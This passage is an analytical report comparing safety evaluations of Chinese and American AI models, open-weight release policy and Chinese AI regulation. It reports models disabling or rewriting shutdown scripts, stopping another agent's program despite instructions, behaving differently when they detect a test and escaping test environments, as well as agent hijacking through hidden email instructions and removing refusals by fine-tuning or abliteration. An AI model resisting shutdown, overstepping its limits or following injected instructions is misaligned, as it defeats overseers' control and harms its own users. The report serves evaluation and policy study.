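GLM-5.2's good record on malicious requests did not extend to hacking tasks with no stated criminal purpose. In the ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which could run to 300 messages, the model worked on building real attacks. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive hacking unless the request looks overtly malicious.

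UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 had a similar outcome. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop attacks or break into a simulated network. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent about two weeks earlier, so a difference of a few points between runs means little.

K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. Even if the tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the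 two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3 would probably do worse against a real company that was watching for attacks.

It isn't obvious that a model should refuse these tasks. Security researchers build attacks to learn which flaws to fix first, and a model that always refused would be less useful to them. A company that controls access to its model can try to tell researchers from criminals by checking who its users are. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't check, so the only safeguard left is for the model to refuse researchers and criminals alike. The July result may be out of date for newer Kimi models, given the curbs on offensive hacking that Wagner and Lindblad reported in *AI Safety in China* in October.

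### Hijacked agents

Agent hijacking means getting an AI agent to follow malicious instructions hidden in material, such as an email, that it reads while doing a task. The victim is the model's own user, so this weakness is different from a willingness to help criminals, and a model could be prone to one and not the other.

In the 2025 evaluation, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on frontier American models to follow such instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all in a simulation. TechRepublic reports that in one of the attacks, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models. R1 failed about nine times as often, but its 37 per cent failure rate is arguably more worrying than the ratio.

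GLM-5.2 did far better in July 2026. CAISI placed each model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents, and tried four malicious tasks through each of the three channels. For every combination, it chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. The second test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task and one channel, with five runs.

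The hijacking results are evidence against the idea that Chinese developers ignore safeguards. But resistance to hijacking also helps sell a model, because businesses don't want an assistant that can be tricked into leaking their passwords, while few customers would pay extra for one that refuses questions about biological viruses. Commercial pressure may explain why GLM-5.2 was strong on resisting hijacking and weaker on biology. If so, American companies should face the same pressure.

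### Resisting shutdown

Two Chinese organisations tested DeepSeek models for loss of control in autumn 2026. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. It found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in scenarios that involved blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent.

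The drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task, since a simple instruction would do little to deter a model whose main goal was to survive. Fangcun's researchers reached a similar view, writing that the model's drive to finish a task can still "override caution". Explicit instructions didn't always work. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though Fangcun had told it not to interfere.

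Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro, published in late November, covered hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails (extra safeguards around the model) and in 12 per cent with them. It showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. Concordia AI also found it worse at covert manipulation than the April version, because its attempts were easier to spot. It was more inclined than the April version to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but still clearly less so than the other models.

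Both groups warn that DeepSeek's models often seemed to recognise a test. Concordia AI saw this frequently on its shutdown benchmark. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, or may ignore a shutdown order because it has inferred that nothing real is at stake. The 39 and 40 per cent figures are therefore poor estimates of behaviour in ordinary use, and may be too high or too low.

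Tests by Shanghai AI Laboratory showed no sign of a divide between American and Chinese models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of recent frontier models in seven areas of risk. None crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow warning line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. In self-replication and deception, most models stayed in the green zone, and the exceptions were certain reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The laboratory's 2026 update of the report covers five areas and leaves out biology, chemistry and collusion between models. It adds tests of how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. Those subjects suit the more capable agents of 2026, but biology tests would have been more useful for comparing the two countries.

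### A single score for risk

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives each model two scores in each field: a capability score for what the model can do, and a safety score for how well it refuses harmful requests or otherwise behaves safely. It combines them into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety.

A simple formula shows the effect, although Concordia AI may weight the scores differently. Let C be capability out of 100 and S safety between 0 and 1:

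risk = C × (1 − S)

A weak model with capability C = 40 and safety S = 0.3 has a risk of 28. A model twice as capable, with S = 0.8, has a risk of 16. If the stronger model's safety fell to 0.6, its risk would double to 32 and it would become the more dangerous of the two.

The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four fields: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The highest risk index on record had risen over the previous year by 31 per cent in hacking, 38 per cent in biology, 17 per cent in chemistry and 50 per cent in loss of control. The indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four fields. Those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell in hacking, biology and chemistry. The index rose sharply for xAI's Grok in loss of control and for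 Tencent's Hunyuan in biology.

If a model family's capability rises from 50 to 80, its safety has to rise from 0.8 to 0.875 to keep the risk index at 10. The index for GPT and Claude therefore probably stayed flat because their safeguards improved along with their abilities. The later decline in the index for DeepSeek and Qwen suggests that their safeguards improved faster than their capabilities for a time, and one would want to see that before dismissing the risk from the next Chinese model.

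The ranking of GPT and Claude also fits the results of the platform's jailbreak test, which used 31 methods. Only 40 per cent of models scored above 80 out of 100, and GPT and Claude were the only families that always did. An American safety organisation reached a compatible result with its own index. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* ranked Claude Opus 4.5 lowest for risk and noted large safety differences among frontier models. Grok's rise shows that the good results of two American companies don't automatically extend to the rest.

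In May 2026, the platform's report for the first quarter found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 on 19 July and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. That increase is much larger than the 17 to 50 per cent in the first report, although some of it may come from new tests or a new scale. Even so, the 2025 decline in the risk indices of DeepSeek and Qwen may not have continued.

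One weakness of any such index is that it can give the same score to a weak model with poor safeguards and a strong model with good ones. If someone defeats the strong model's safeguards, its risk in the formula rises to its full capability. Anyone who downloads an open model can do this by removing its refusals, so an open model's safety score applies only to unmodified copies.

### Models compared with products

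Test results depend heavily on whether testers include a developer's filters or only the model's trained refusals, and testers haven't done this the same way for American and Chinese models.

In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI turned off the American models' filters to measure capability and turned them on to measure safeguards and hijacking. It downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers with only their trained refusals. The biology result therefore compares a Chinese model without filters to an American model with them. This fairly reflects what somebody looking for help would get from a downloaded GLM and from Claude, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai trains its models to refuse less than Anthropic does, or whether Z.ai's own service is less safe than Anthropic's. CAISI says that tests on the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

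Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro with and without guardrails. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, and made it at least as safe as comparable open models. Guardrails alone could therefore account for a gap of up to 47 points between a Chinese model tested without them and an American model tested with them. The 86-point gap in CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test is probably too big for guardrails alone to explain, although CAISI's compliance rate and Concordia's safety score aren't quite the same measure.

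The shutdown tests are harder to interpret. Fangcun got its 39 per cent through DeepSeek's public service, which might be expected to have guardrails, yet the figure is close to Concordia AI's result without guardrails. The two groups used different models and tests, and filters for dangerous chemistry may not detect an agent editing a shutdown script.

The American models again had their filters off in the Kimi K3 test. This is the right way to compare raw ability, but K3's 17 steps and the American models' 28.5 therefore don't show what an ordinary customer could get from either. For the same reason, the test has no result for the American models' safeguards to compare with its result for K3's.

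Test results also go out of date, whether they are worrying or reassuring. The 94 per cent figure came from a model that was already several versions old when Anthropic cited it in May 2026. CAISI's report on V4 Pro that month covered capability and cost but not safeguards, so critics of DeepSeek had no newer CAISI figure to cite. PACEbench, a 2025 hacking benchmark that Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to build, tested seven frontier models and found that none could get past real cyber defences. The researchers concluded that models didn't yet pose a significant threat, but that would need fresh tests now that an open-weight model can sometimes complete a 32-step attack on an undefended network.

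### Testers with an interest in the result

CAISI has a mandate to evaluate Chinese models for capability, security flaws and foreign influence. When it published the DeepSeek results, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that they showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Because CAISI reports on Chinese models and uses American ones as the reference, most of the faults it publishes will be those of Chinese models.

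Some of CAISI's measurements have little to do with catastrophic risk. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models. In a later test, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of such narratives in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. These results are evidence about the Chinese state's influence on what models say, and they shouldn't count towards a claim that DeepSeek's models are more likely to help somebody make a weapon.

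Concordia AI depends on companies' cooperation, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism of them. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the V4 Pro assessment, though Concordia AI says that the fee didn't depend on the results and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto them. Concordia AI also works with Z.ai, one of the companies whose models it used for comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from both organisations, and three of the five from Concordia AI also co-wrote the DeepSeek assessment.

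Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek, which makes its criticism more credible. But its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the state-run Global Times that the problems weren't specific to DeepSeek and that open-weight models allow more outside scrutiny than closed ones. The newspaper's article, *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, also reports that DeepSeek came close to or matched leading closed models in several areas, which Reuters didn't mention.

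The most credible findings are those that go against the tester's interest. CAISI gained nothing politically by reporting that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, and Concordia AI can't have pleased its client with the 40 per cent figure on shutdown. Despite their different loyalties, both testers find that the best Chinese models are less capable than the best American ones, and that determined attackers can break open models without added safeguards more easily than products that have them.

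DeepSeek's decision to pay for an outside test is a change, since it reported no danger tests with V4 in April. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that Tencent also had Fangcun and the Israeli-American company Alice review its Hy4 model. But Concordia AI's assessment came out more than three months after the August version of V4 Pro, so DeepSeek can't have used it in deciding to release that version.

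### Against American open models

Most of these comparisons test open-weight Chinese models against closed American ones, so an apparent difference between the countries may instead be due to how the models were released. Comparing Chinese models with American open-weight models would help separate the effects of country and release method.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the obvious 2025 model to compare with DeepSeek's, and it was a reasonable match in ability. CAISI reported that it solved 49.5 per cent of the tasks in the Cybench hacking benchmark, against 40.0 per cent for DeepSeek's V3.1 and 35.5 per cent for R1-0528. V3.1 did better on software engineering, with 54.8 per cent against 42.6 per cent for gpt-oss. NIST lists gpt-oss among the four American models in the evaluation but gives a single jailbreak figure of 8 per cent for the American group, without saying which models were in it.

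If the group's average of 8 per cent covered all four models equally, gpt-oss complied with at most about 32 per cent of the requests (4 × 8), even if the other three refused everything. DeepSeek's 94 per cent would still be about three times as high. By the same reasoning, the attack that worked on R1 in 37 per cent of tests worked on gpt-oss in at most about 16 per cent. DeepSeek would then have done worse than gpt-oss on both tests, and the gap would reflect how it had trained its models in 2025 rather than their openness. If NIST left gpt-oss out of the group, openness would remain a possible explanation.

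No such limit exists for the 2026 results, because all the open models CAISI tested alongside GLM-5.2 for safeguards were Chinese. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 answers more biology questions than American models may therefore reflect the model's openness. Concordia AI's first report offers some support for that reading. Across the 15 developers, open and closed models had similar safety levels overall, but open ones scored notably lower on biology. But many leading open models are Chinese, so that comparison can't fully separate openness from nationality either.

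Well-matched American and Chinese open models are now hard to find, because the strongest open models of 2026 are Chinese and there may be no American one of similar ability. Testers could instead compare closed models. Alibaba keeps its larger Qwen 4 closed, so they could test it against Claude through each company's public service, with both companies' filters on. That would come closer to comparing how careful the two developers are than anything CAISI or Concordia AI has published so far.

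## Open and closed release of model weights

Suppose a criminal asks a model to help write ransomware. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can filter his requests, notice a suspicious pattern and close his account. It can also repair any weakness he exploited, or withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Once the weights are public, he can run a copy on his own machines, where the developer can't see what he does. The developer can still publish a corrected version, but he doesn't have to use it.

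The only safeguard left is the model's own refusals, and people can remove those too. One way is to train the model a little further on examples in which it complies. Another, which hobbyists call abliteration, is to find the internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edit it out of the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that getting around a model's safeguards takes little expertise or money, and that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions with the safeguards removed. Lawfare cites research from May 2026 that found removal quick and easy.

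UK AISI hardly needed such methods for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after being asked again a few times. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro is worse at hacking, and extra attempts are useless on a step it can never complete, but they help with steps it completes occasionally.

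The largest open-weight models are hard to run privately. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China's national security with them. The United States has the computing power, but it also has better models of its own. This argument is reasonable for attacks on a state but less reassuring about ordinary crime, especially since developers also publish smaller models. At one byte per parameter, just holding the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion, needs four. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hackers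 had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, though they don't report how much it helped.

### What openness offers in return

Users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it staying the same. Researchers can study its internals, which some safety research requires, including some of UK AISI's.

Alibaba's Qwen models show that this scrutiny is useful and that the privacy has limits. Cohere Labs, a research group, found that one of them, running offline, tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that security companies reproduced the behaviour and thought an accident in training more likely than a deliberate backdoor, although none ruled out a backdoor. Outsiders could run this test only because they had the model. They can't run it on a closed model,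 which sends the user's data to its developer in normal use.

Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to patch its security, according to ChinaTalk's *china on the hugging face incident*. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected old systems. This argument works well for hospitals and small firms outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for vetted users. But they also have to install the fixes, and someone with the same model could attack before they do.

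### A difference between countries or between business strategies?

American companies publish weights too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Meta with Muse Glimmer, while ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Some companies have changed their approach, which is hard to explain by nationality. Baidu gave up a closed strategy and began to publish some of its flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Z.ai's flagship was closed in 2024. A Z.ai director said the company reconsidered after DeepSeek's R1 showed how much fame an open model could bring, and that Americans wouldn't accept a Chinese company's paid API anyway.

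Alibaba has alternated between open and closed releases. It sold the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, which Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, attributes mainly to its large cloud business. It also kept Qwen 3.7 closed, then promised to publish Qwen 3.8. By November it had unveiled its newest flagship without releasing the weights. Chinese media described an argument inside the company in January between engineers who wanted full release and managers who wanted revenue. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in ASPI's The Strategist, reports that Moonshot's staff described a similar split.

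Nationality still affects the business case for releasing weights. Chinese companies are short of chips, which makes it hard to serve many customers while training the next model, and publishing the weights lets other people supply the chips. If that is an important motive, chip controls may be encouraging the open releases that worry supporters of the controls. Chinese companies also have to overcome foreign distrust, and their government encourages openness. Alibaba's promise about Qwen 3.8 came two days after Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech.

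Releasing model weights openly looks like a business strategy that suits Chinese companies' position, so it is weak evidence about how careful they are. It still affects the risk they add, because the strongest open models are Chinese.

It is fairer to compare how carefully companies act when they do release weights. In one case in 2025, OpenAI was visibly more careful than DeepSeek and Alibaba. It delayed gpt-oss in July for more safety testing. OpenAI trained the model to do malicious tasks, to see how dangerous misuse could make it, and decided that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than those already available. This is the right kind of test for an open model, because it doesn't rely on safeguards that users can remove. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, according to Özcan and colleagues.

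They also point out a weakness in OpenAI's standard, which shifts with each release. If ten releases in a row are each 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, every one might pass, and the tenth would be 63 per cent more dangerous than the model before the first.

### Staged release and weaker hackers

By August 2026 Z.ai was taking more visible precautions. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one cyber benchmark. During the delay, Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. It published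 the weights before the end of the month.

A delay like this can do some good, because the flaws GLM-5.3 finds first are probably among those that attackers using it would find first. But the delay is temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and can keep that requirement for as long as they like.

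Z.ai also kept a public list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said included only flaws that were already public. According to Colville in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Z.ai later took the list down and said future findings would appear in state databases. This change could make the model's findings less useful to defenders outside China.

Moonshot tried to limit the model's own hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in late October, by removing cyber-related material from the training data and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised. Removing knowledge should last longer than training a model to refuse. Someone who downloads a model that has learned how to attack a server but is trained to refuse only has to undo the refusal. If the model never learned, they have to find the material and train the model on it, which takes more data, skill and computing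 power.

The effect was modest. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, and a similar version without the curbs scored 90.5 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, which notes that nobody had independently verified the results. The previous model had scored 33. Without the curbs the score would have risen by 57.5 points, so they removed

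9.5 / 57.5 = 17 per cent

of the improvement. It is also true that the filtered model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one (19 per cent of the time against 9.5), which sounds better for Moonshot. But an attacker choosing between K3.1 Pro and its predecessor still gets a far stronger tool. Moonshot's explanation is that better general coding data also improved the model's hacking. If so, filtering can't achieve much more without making the model worse at ordinary programming, which is what customers want it for.

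Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, found K3.1 Pro the most capable open model on its cyber benchmarks and reported that the model refused no questions on safety grounds. Moonshot published the weights on 5 November. It had said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and K3.1 Pro was three points behind Mythos 5, a closed model, on one important benchmark. But open weights that only match a closed model can still do harm, because the closed model may be available only to registered users. A better test would compare K3.1 Pro with the models a criminal could already download.

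Tencent also reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Ding and Anderson describe these curbs as following a government proposal to ban exports of offensive AI tools, but the proposal can't have caused all of them. The government published the proposal on 16 October, about a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot must have filtered its training data well before that. Moonshot may have been responding to earlier signals or to its own worries.

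### What Beijing wants

In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called on countries to encourage "open source and openness", which many commentators took as a commitment to open weights. ASPI disagrees in its analysis. The phrase goes back to 2017 and covers the sharing of software, data and research as well as models. Xi then spoke about risk and keeping AI controllable, and Webster reads the speech as evidence that the government hasn't decided how to balance openness and control.

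The Chinese government has reasons to like open models. Cheung and Wang argue that open models partly offset the country's shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve them for free, and that Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to them. The government, banks and the army can run the models offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Open models also lead other countries to depend on Chinese technology.

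Chinese scholars have proposed tiered governance, with stricter rules for more dangerous models. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers at a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May. Developers would register ordinary open models with the government, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive models would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid publishing any model whose weights could help someone learn how to make biological or chemical weapons.

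The October proposal is much like Chen's. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them related to AI. The table summarises the main AI provisions, drawing on Colville's account in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ban on export | AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments or copying itself; models trained on the most sensitive class of Chinese data; frontier agents for military, core government or critical infrastructure use |
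| Licence needed | Weights, source code and designs of frontier models; tools that find and exploit software flaws; other frontier agents; designs for AI chips; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| No licence needed | Use of a model through a website, app or paid connection; technology that is already public |

A model counts as frontier if it meets any of three tests: training with at least 10²⁶ calculations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on a public ranking. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs in October used about a fifth of that many calculations, and only four Chinese models had at least two trillion parameters. The third test is very broad because the rankings can cover usage, efficiency and even safety, so a model could need a licence for ranking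 among the ten safest in the world.

That detail suggests that the controls have aims besides preventing harm. ChinaTalk interprets many of them as protecting intellectual property. The commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, gives security reasons, including keeping AI that writes and modifies malicious code away from criminals and other malicious groups.

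For most open models the effect may be small. The ministry promised "automatic licensing" for open releases, under which a company could export as soon as it registered. Nobody knows how fast that would be, but Colville notes that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. A temporary registration requirement took effect at once, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October. Two weeks later, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which is also above the two-trillion limit. The exemption for public technology even gives companies a reason to publish before the final rules arrive.

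The ban on dangerous cyber capabilities could matter much more. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the final wording will determine whether a future Kimi model falls under the ban or only needs a licence. If China enforced the ban strictly, it would have a legal limit on publishing dangerous weights. The United States had no legal tool for controlling weights as of August, according to Cheung and Wang.

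Officials may also be relying on China's lag behind American developers. Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans will probably run into any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block the next open release. This plan is sensible for dangers that the Americans notice and disclose, but less useful against one that shows up only after thousands of people have modified a model. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the technology policy analyst Kendra Schaefer and the host, Andrew Polk, discuss the possibility that a major security incident would lead Beijing to change its mind and close off its models without explaining what had happened.

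### What a delay is worth

Delaying an open model that trails the closed ones by about six months gives defenders more time to prepare before anyone can download the same abilities. This is probably the best argument for selective slowing that doesn't assume Chinese developers are careless.

How much the extra time is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose, for illustration, that they fix 15 per cent of the remaining flaws each month and an equivalent open model arrives after six months. The share still unfixed is then

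0.85⁶ = 38 per cent

If defenders fix 15 per cent of the remaining flaws each month and chip controls delay the open model by three more months, the share still unfixed at its release falls from 38 per cent to 0.85⁹ = 23 per cent, a substantial gain. If defenders fix only 2 per cent a month, the same delay reduces the share from 89 to 83 per cent. If they fix half of what remains every month, fewer than 2 per cent of the flaws are left after six months, so the delay hardly matters. The delay helps most when defenders are making steady progress but haven't finished. At 15 per cent a month, defenders would fix about 8 per cent of the flaws in Z.ai's two weeks, though perhaps some of the worst.

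The calculation assumes that defenders get the closed model first and that its safeguards keep attackers out. If criminals can already jailbreak the closed model, they have less need to wait for an open one. Extra time also helps only where defenders have something to fix. A few months would help much less against a new virus, unless governments used them to build up vaccines, screening of DNA orders or other protection.

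Slowing Chinese developers would also delay the spread of capabilities only until another company released a comparable open model. Suppose the best Chinese open model is six months behind the closed frontier and the best open model from anywhere else is ten months behind. Delaying every Chinese developer by eight months would delay the spread by only four, because the other company's model would arrive first. The spread would be delayed longer if American and European companies also kept their most dangerous weights closed, and less if Meta or Mistral caught up.

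Chip controls are also an imprecise way to reduce this risk. They slow ByteDance, which keeps its main models closed, as well as Moonshot, and they don't restrict American open releases. A rule against publishing weights above some level of danger would directly restrict risky releases by any developer, and its protection wouldn't run out after three months. Both governments would have to enforce the rule, or at least tolerate each other's version. Lawfare, which supports the chip controls and thinks they are working, suspects that neither government will be happy once anyone can download a powerful hacking tool, and sees room for the two to cooperate. A supporter of selective slowing could therefore want both policies, with chip controls delaying the risk until such a rule exists.

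## What each government requires of its developers and can demand from them

A government can make its AI developers more careful by requiring tests or stopping a release, and it can use their systems for its own harmful ends. The same government can do both. For example, a regulator that inspects every model before launch might catch a dangerous one, but it might also use the inspections to make models better at censorship.

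### What a Chinese developer must do before a launch

Before Z.ai can offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public, it must register the product with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, supply documentation and pass a security assessment. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes this assessment as mandatory and broadly defined. Rules from 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and to refuse to produce content that "subverts state power". They also give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Technical standards turn these rules into tests that models must pass. Z.ai must also label what its chatbot generates, under standards that took effect in 2025.

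The Cyberspace Administration of China can delay product releases. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the agency finished its rules on generative AI, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard. American developers have not routinely had to wait for a regulator's approval before releasing products.

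But the assessment mostly looks for political and social harms. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) write that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main aim of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the July AI conference in Shanghai, found regulators still focused on content rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The 2023 rules also cover only services offered to the public in China. A company doesn't have to complete the assessment before using a new model internally, however capable the model is.

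The duty to report accidents is similarly limited. Network operators in China have a general duty to report cybersecurity incidents. A September 2025 guide helps companies classify, grade and respond to AI incidents. AI Safety in China notes that the guide doesn't explicitly cover frontier risks, though the reporting channels it sets up could one day be used for more serious incidents. A recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no binding duties for AI developers.

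Some newer rules come closer to addressing catastrophic risk. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees and have them review AI projects before they go ahead. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The measures could matter more than the launch assessment because they apply to research that the public never sees. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), their effect depends on details still to come, such as how reviewers should assess risk.

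A May 2026 policy on AI agents lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. A mandatory national standard on agent safety is also being drafted, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the first in the world.

The government seems willing to relax rules that companies find hard to follow. The draft of its regulation on AI companions required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed to be at risk of suicide. The final version, in force since 15 July 2026, requires only "necessary intervention measures" and a message to a guardian or emergency contact. However, the protections for children became stricter, including a ban on virtual partners for minors. If the agent standard is relaxed in the same way, its most expensive requirements may be dropped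 before it is final.

China has no general AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have proposed one, but two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a comprehensive law as too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The Chinese document that deals most directly with loss of control, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, is voluntary. The standards body TC260 published it on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs TC260's AI safety group.

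The first version, from 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second, from 2025, added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In the third, TC260 treats part of the problem as already here, describing models that disabled shutdown scripts and kept working, models that hid their abilities once they recognised a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face two months earlier. TC260 also writes that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction will exceed human control.

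The 2025 version warned that terrorists and extremists might get knowledge about biological weapons from AI systems, and told developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data. This is a stronger measure than training a model to refuse, for the same reason that Moonshot's filtering of hacking material is. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a Korean commentary, reports that version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks on American lists and many that those lists omit, such as threats to state ideology. Wagner and Lindblad reported in the same month that China's AI regulator had raised concerns about both loss of control and AI in biology.

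One of the additions is export controls by "individual countries," which TC260 lists as a safety risk of AI because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. Chinese and American officials could therefore both promise to reduce AI risk while disagreeing about whether chip controls increase or reduce it.

The framework is not legally binding, but parts of it may become so. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Four months after the first version, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it, and the labelling standards were in force within about a year. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

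It is hard to tell how much China's leaders care about loss of control in particular. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech doubted that he meant the phrase as AI safety researchers do. AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk in 2025 but gave it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The concern seems to have become more concrete since then. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Overall, Chinese regulators now describe these dangers about as clearly as American companies do, but have not yet required any company to hold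 back a model because of them.

### What American law requires

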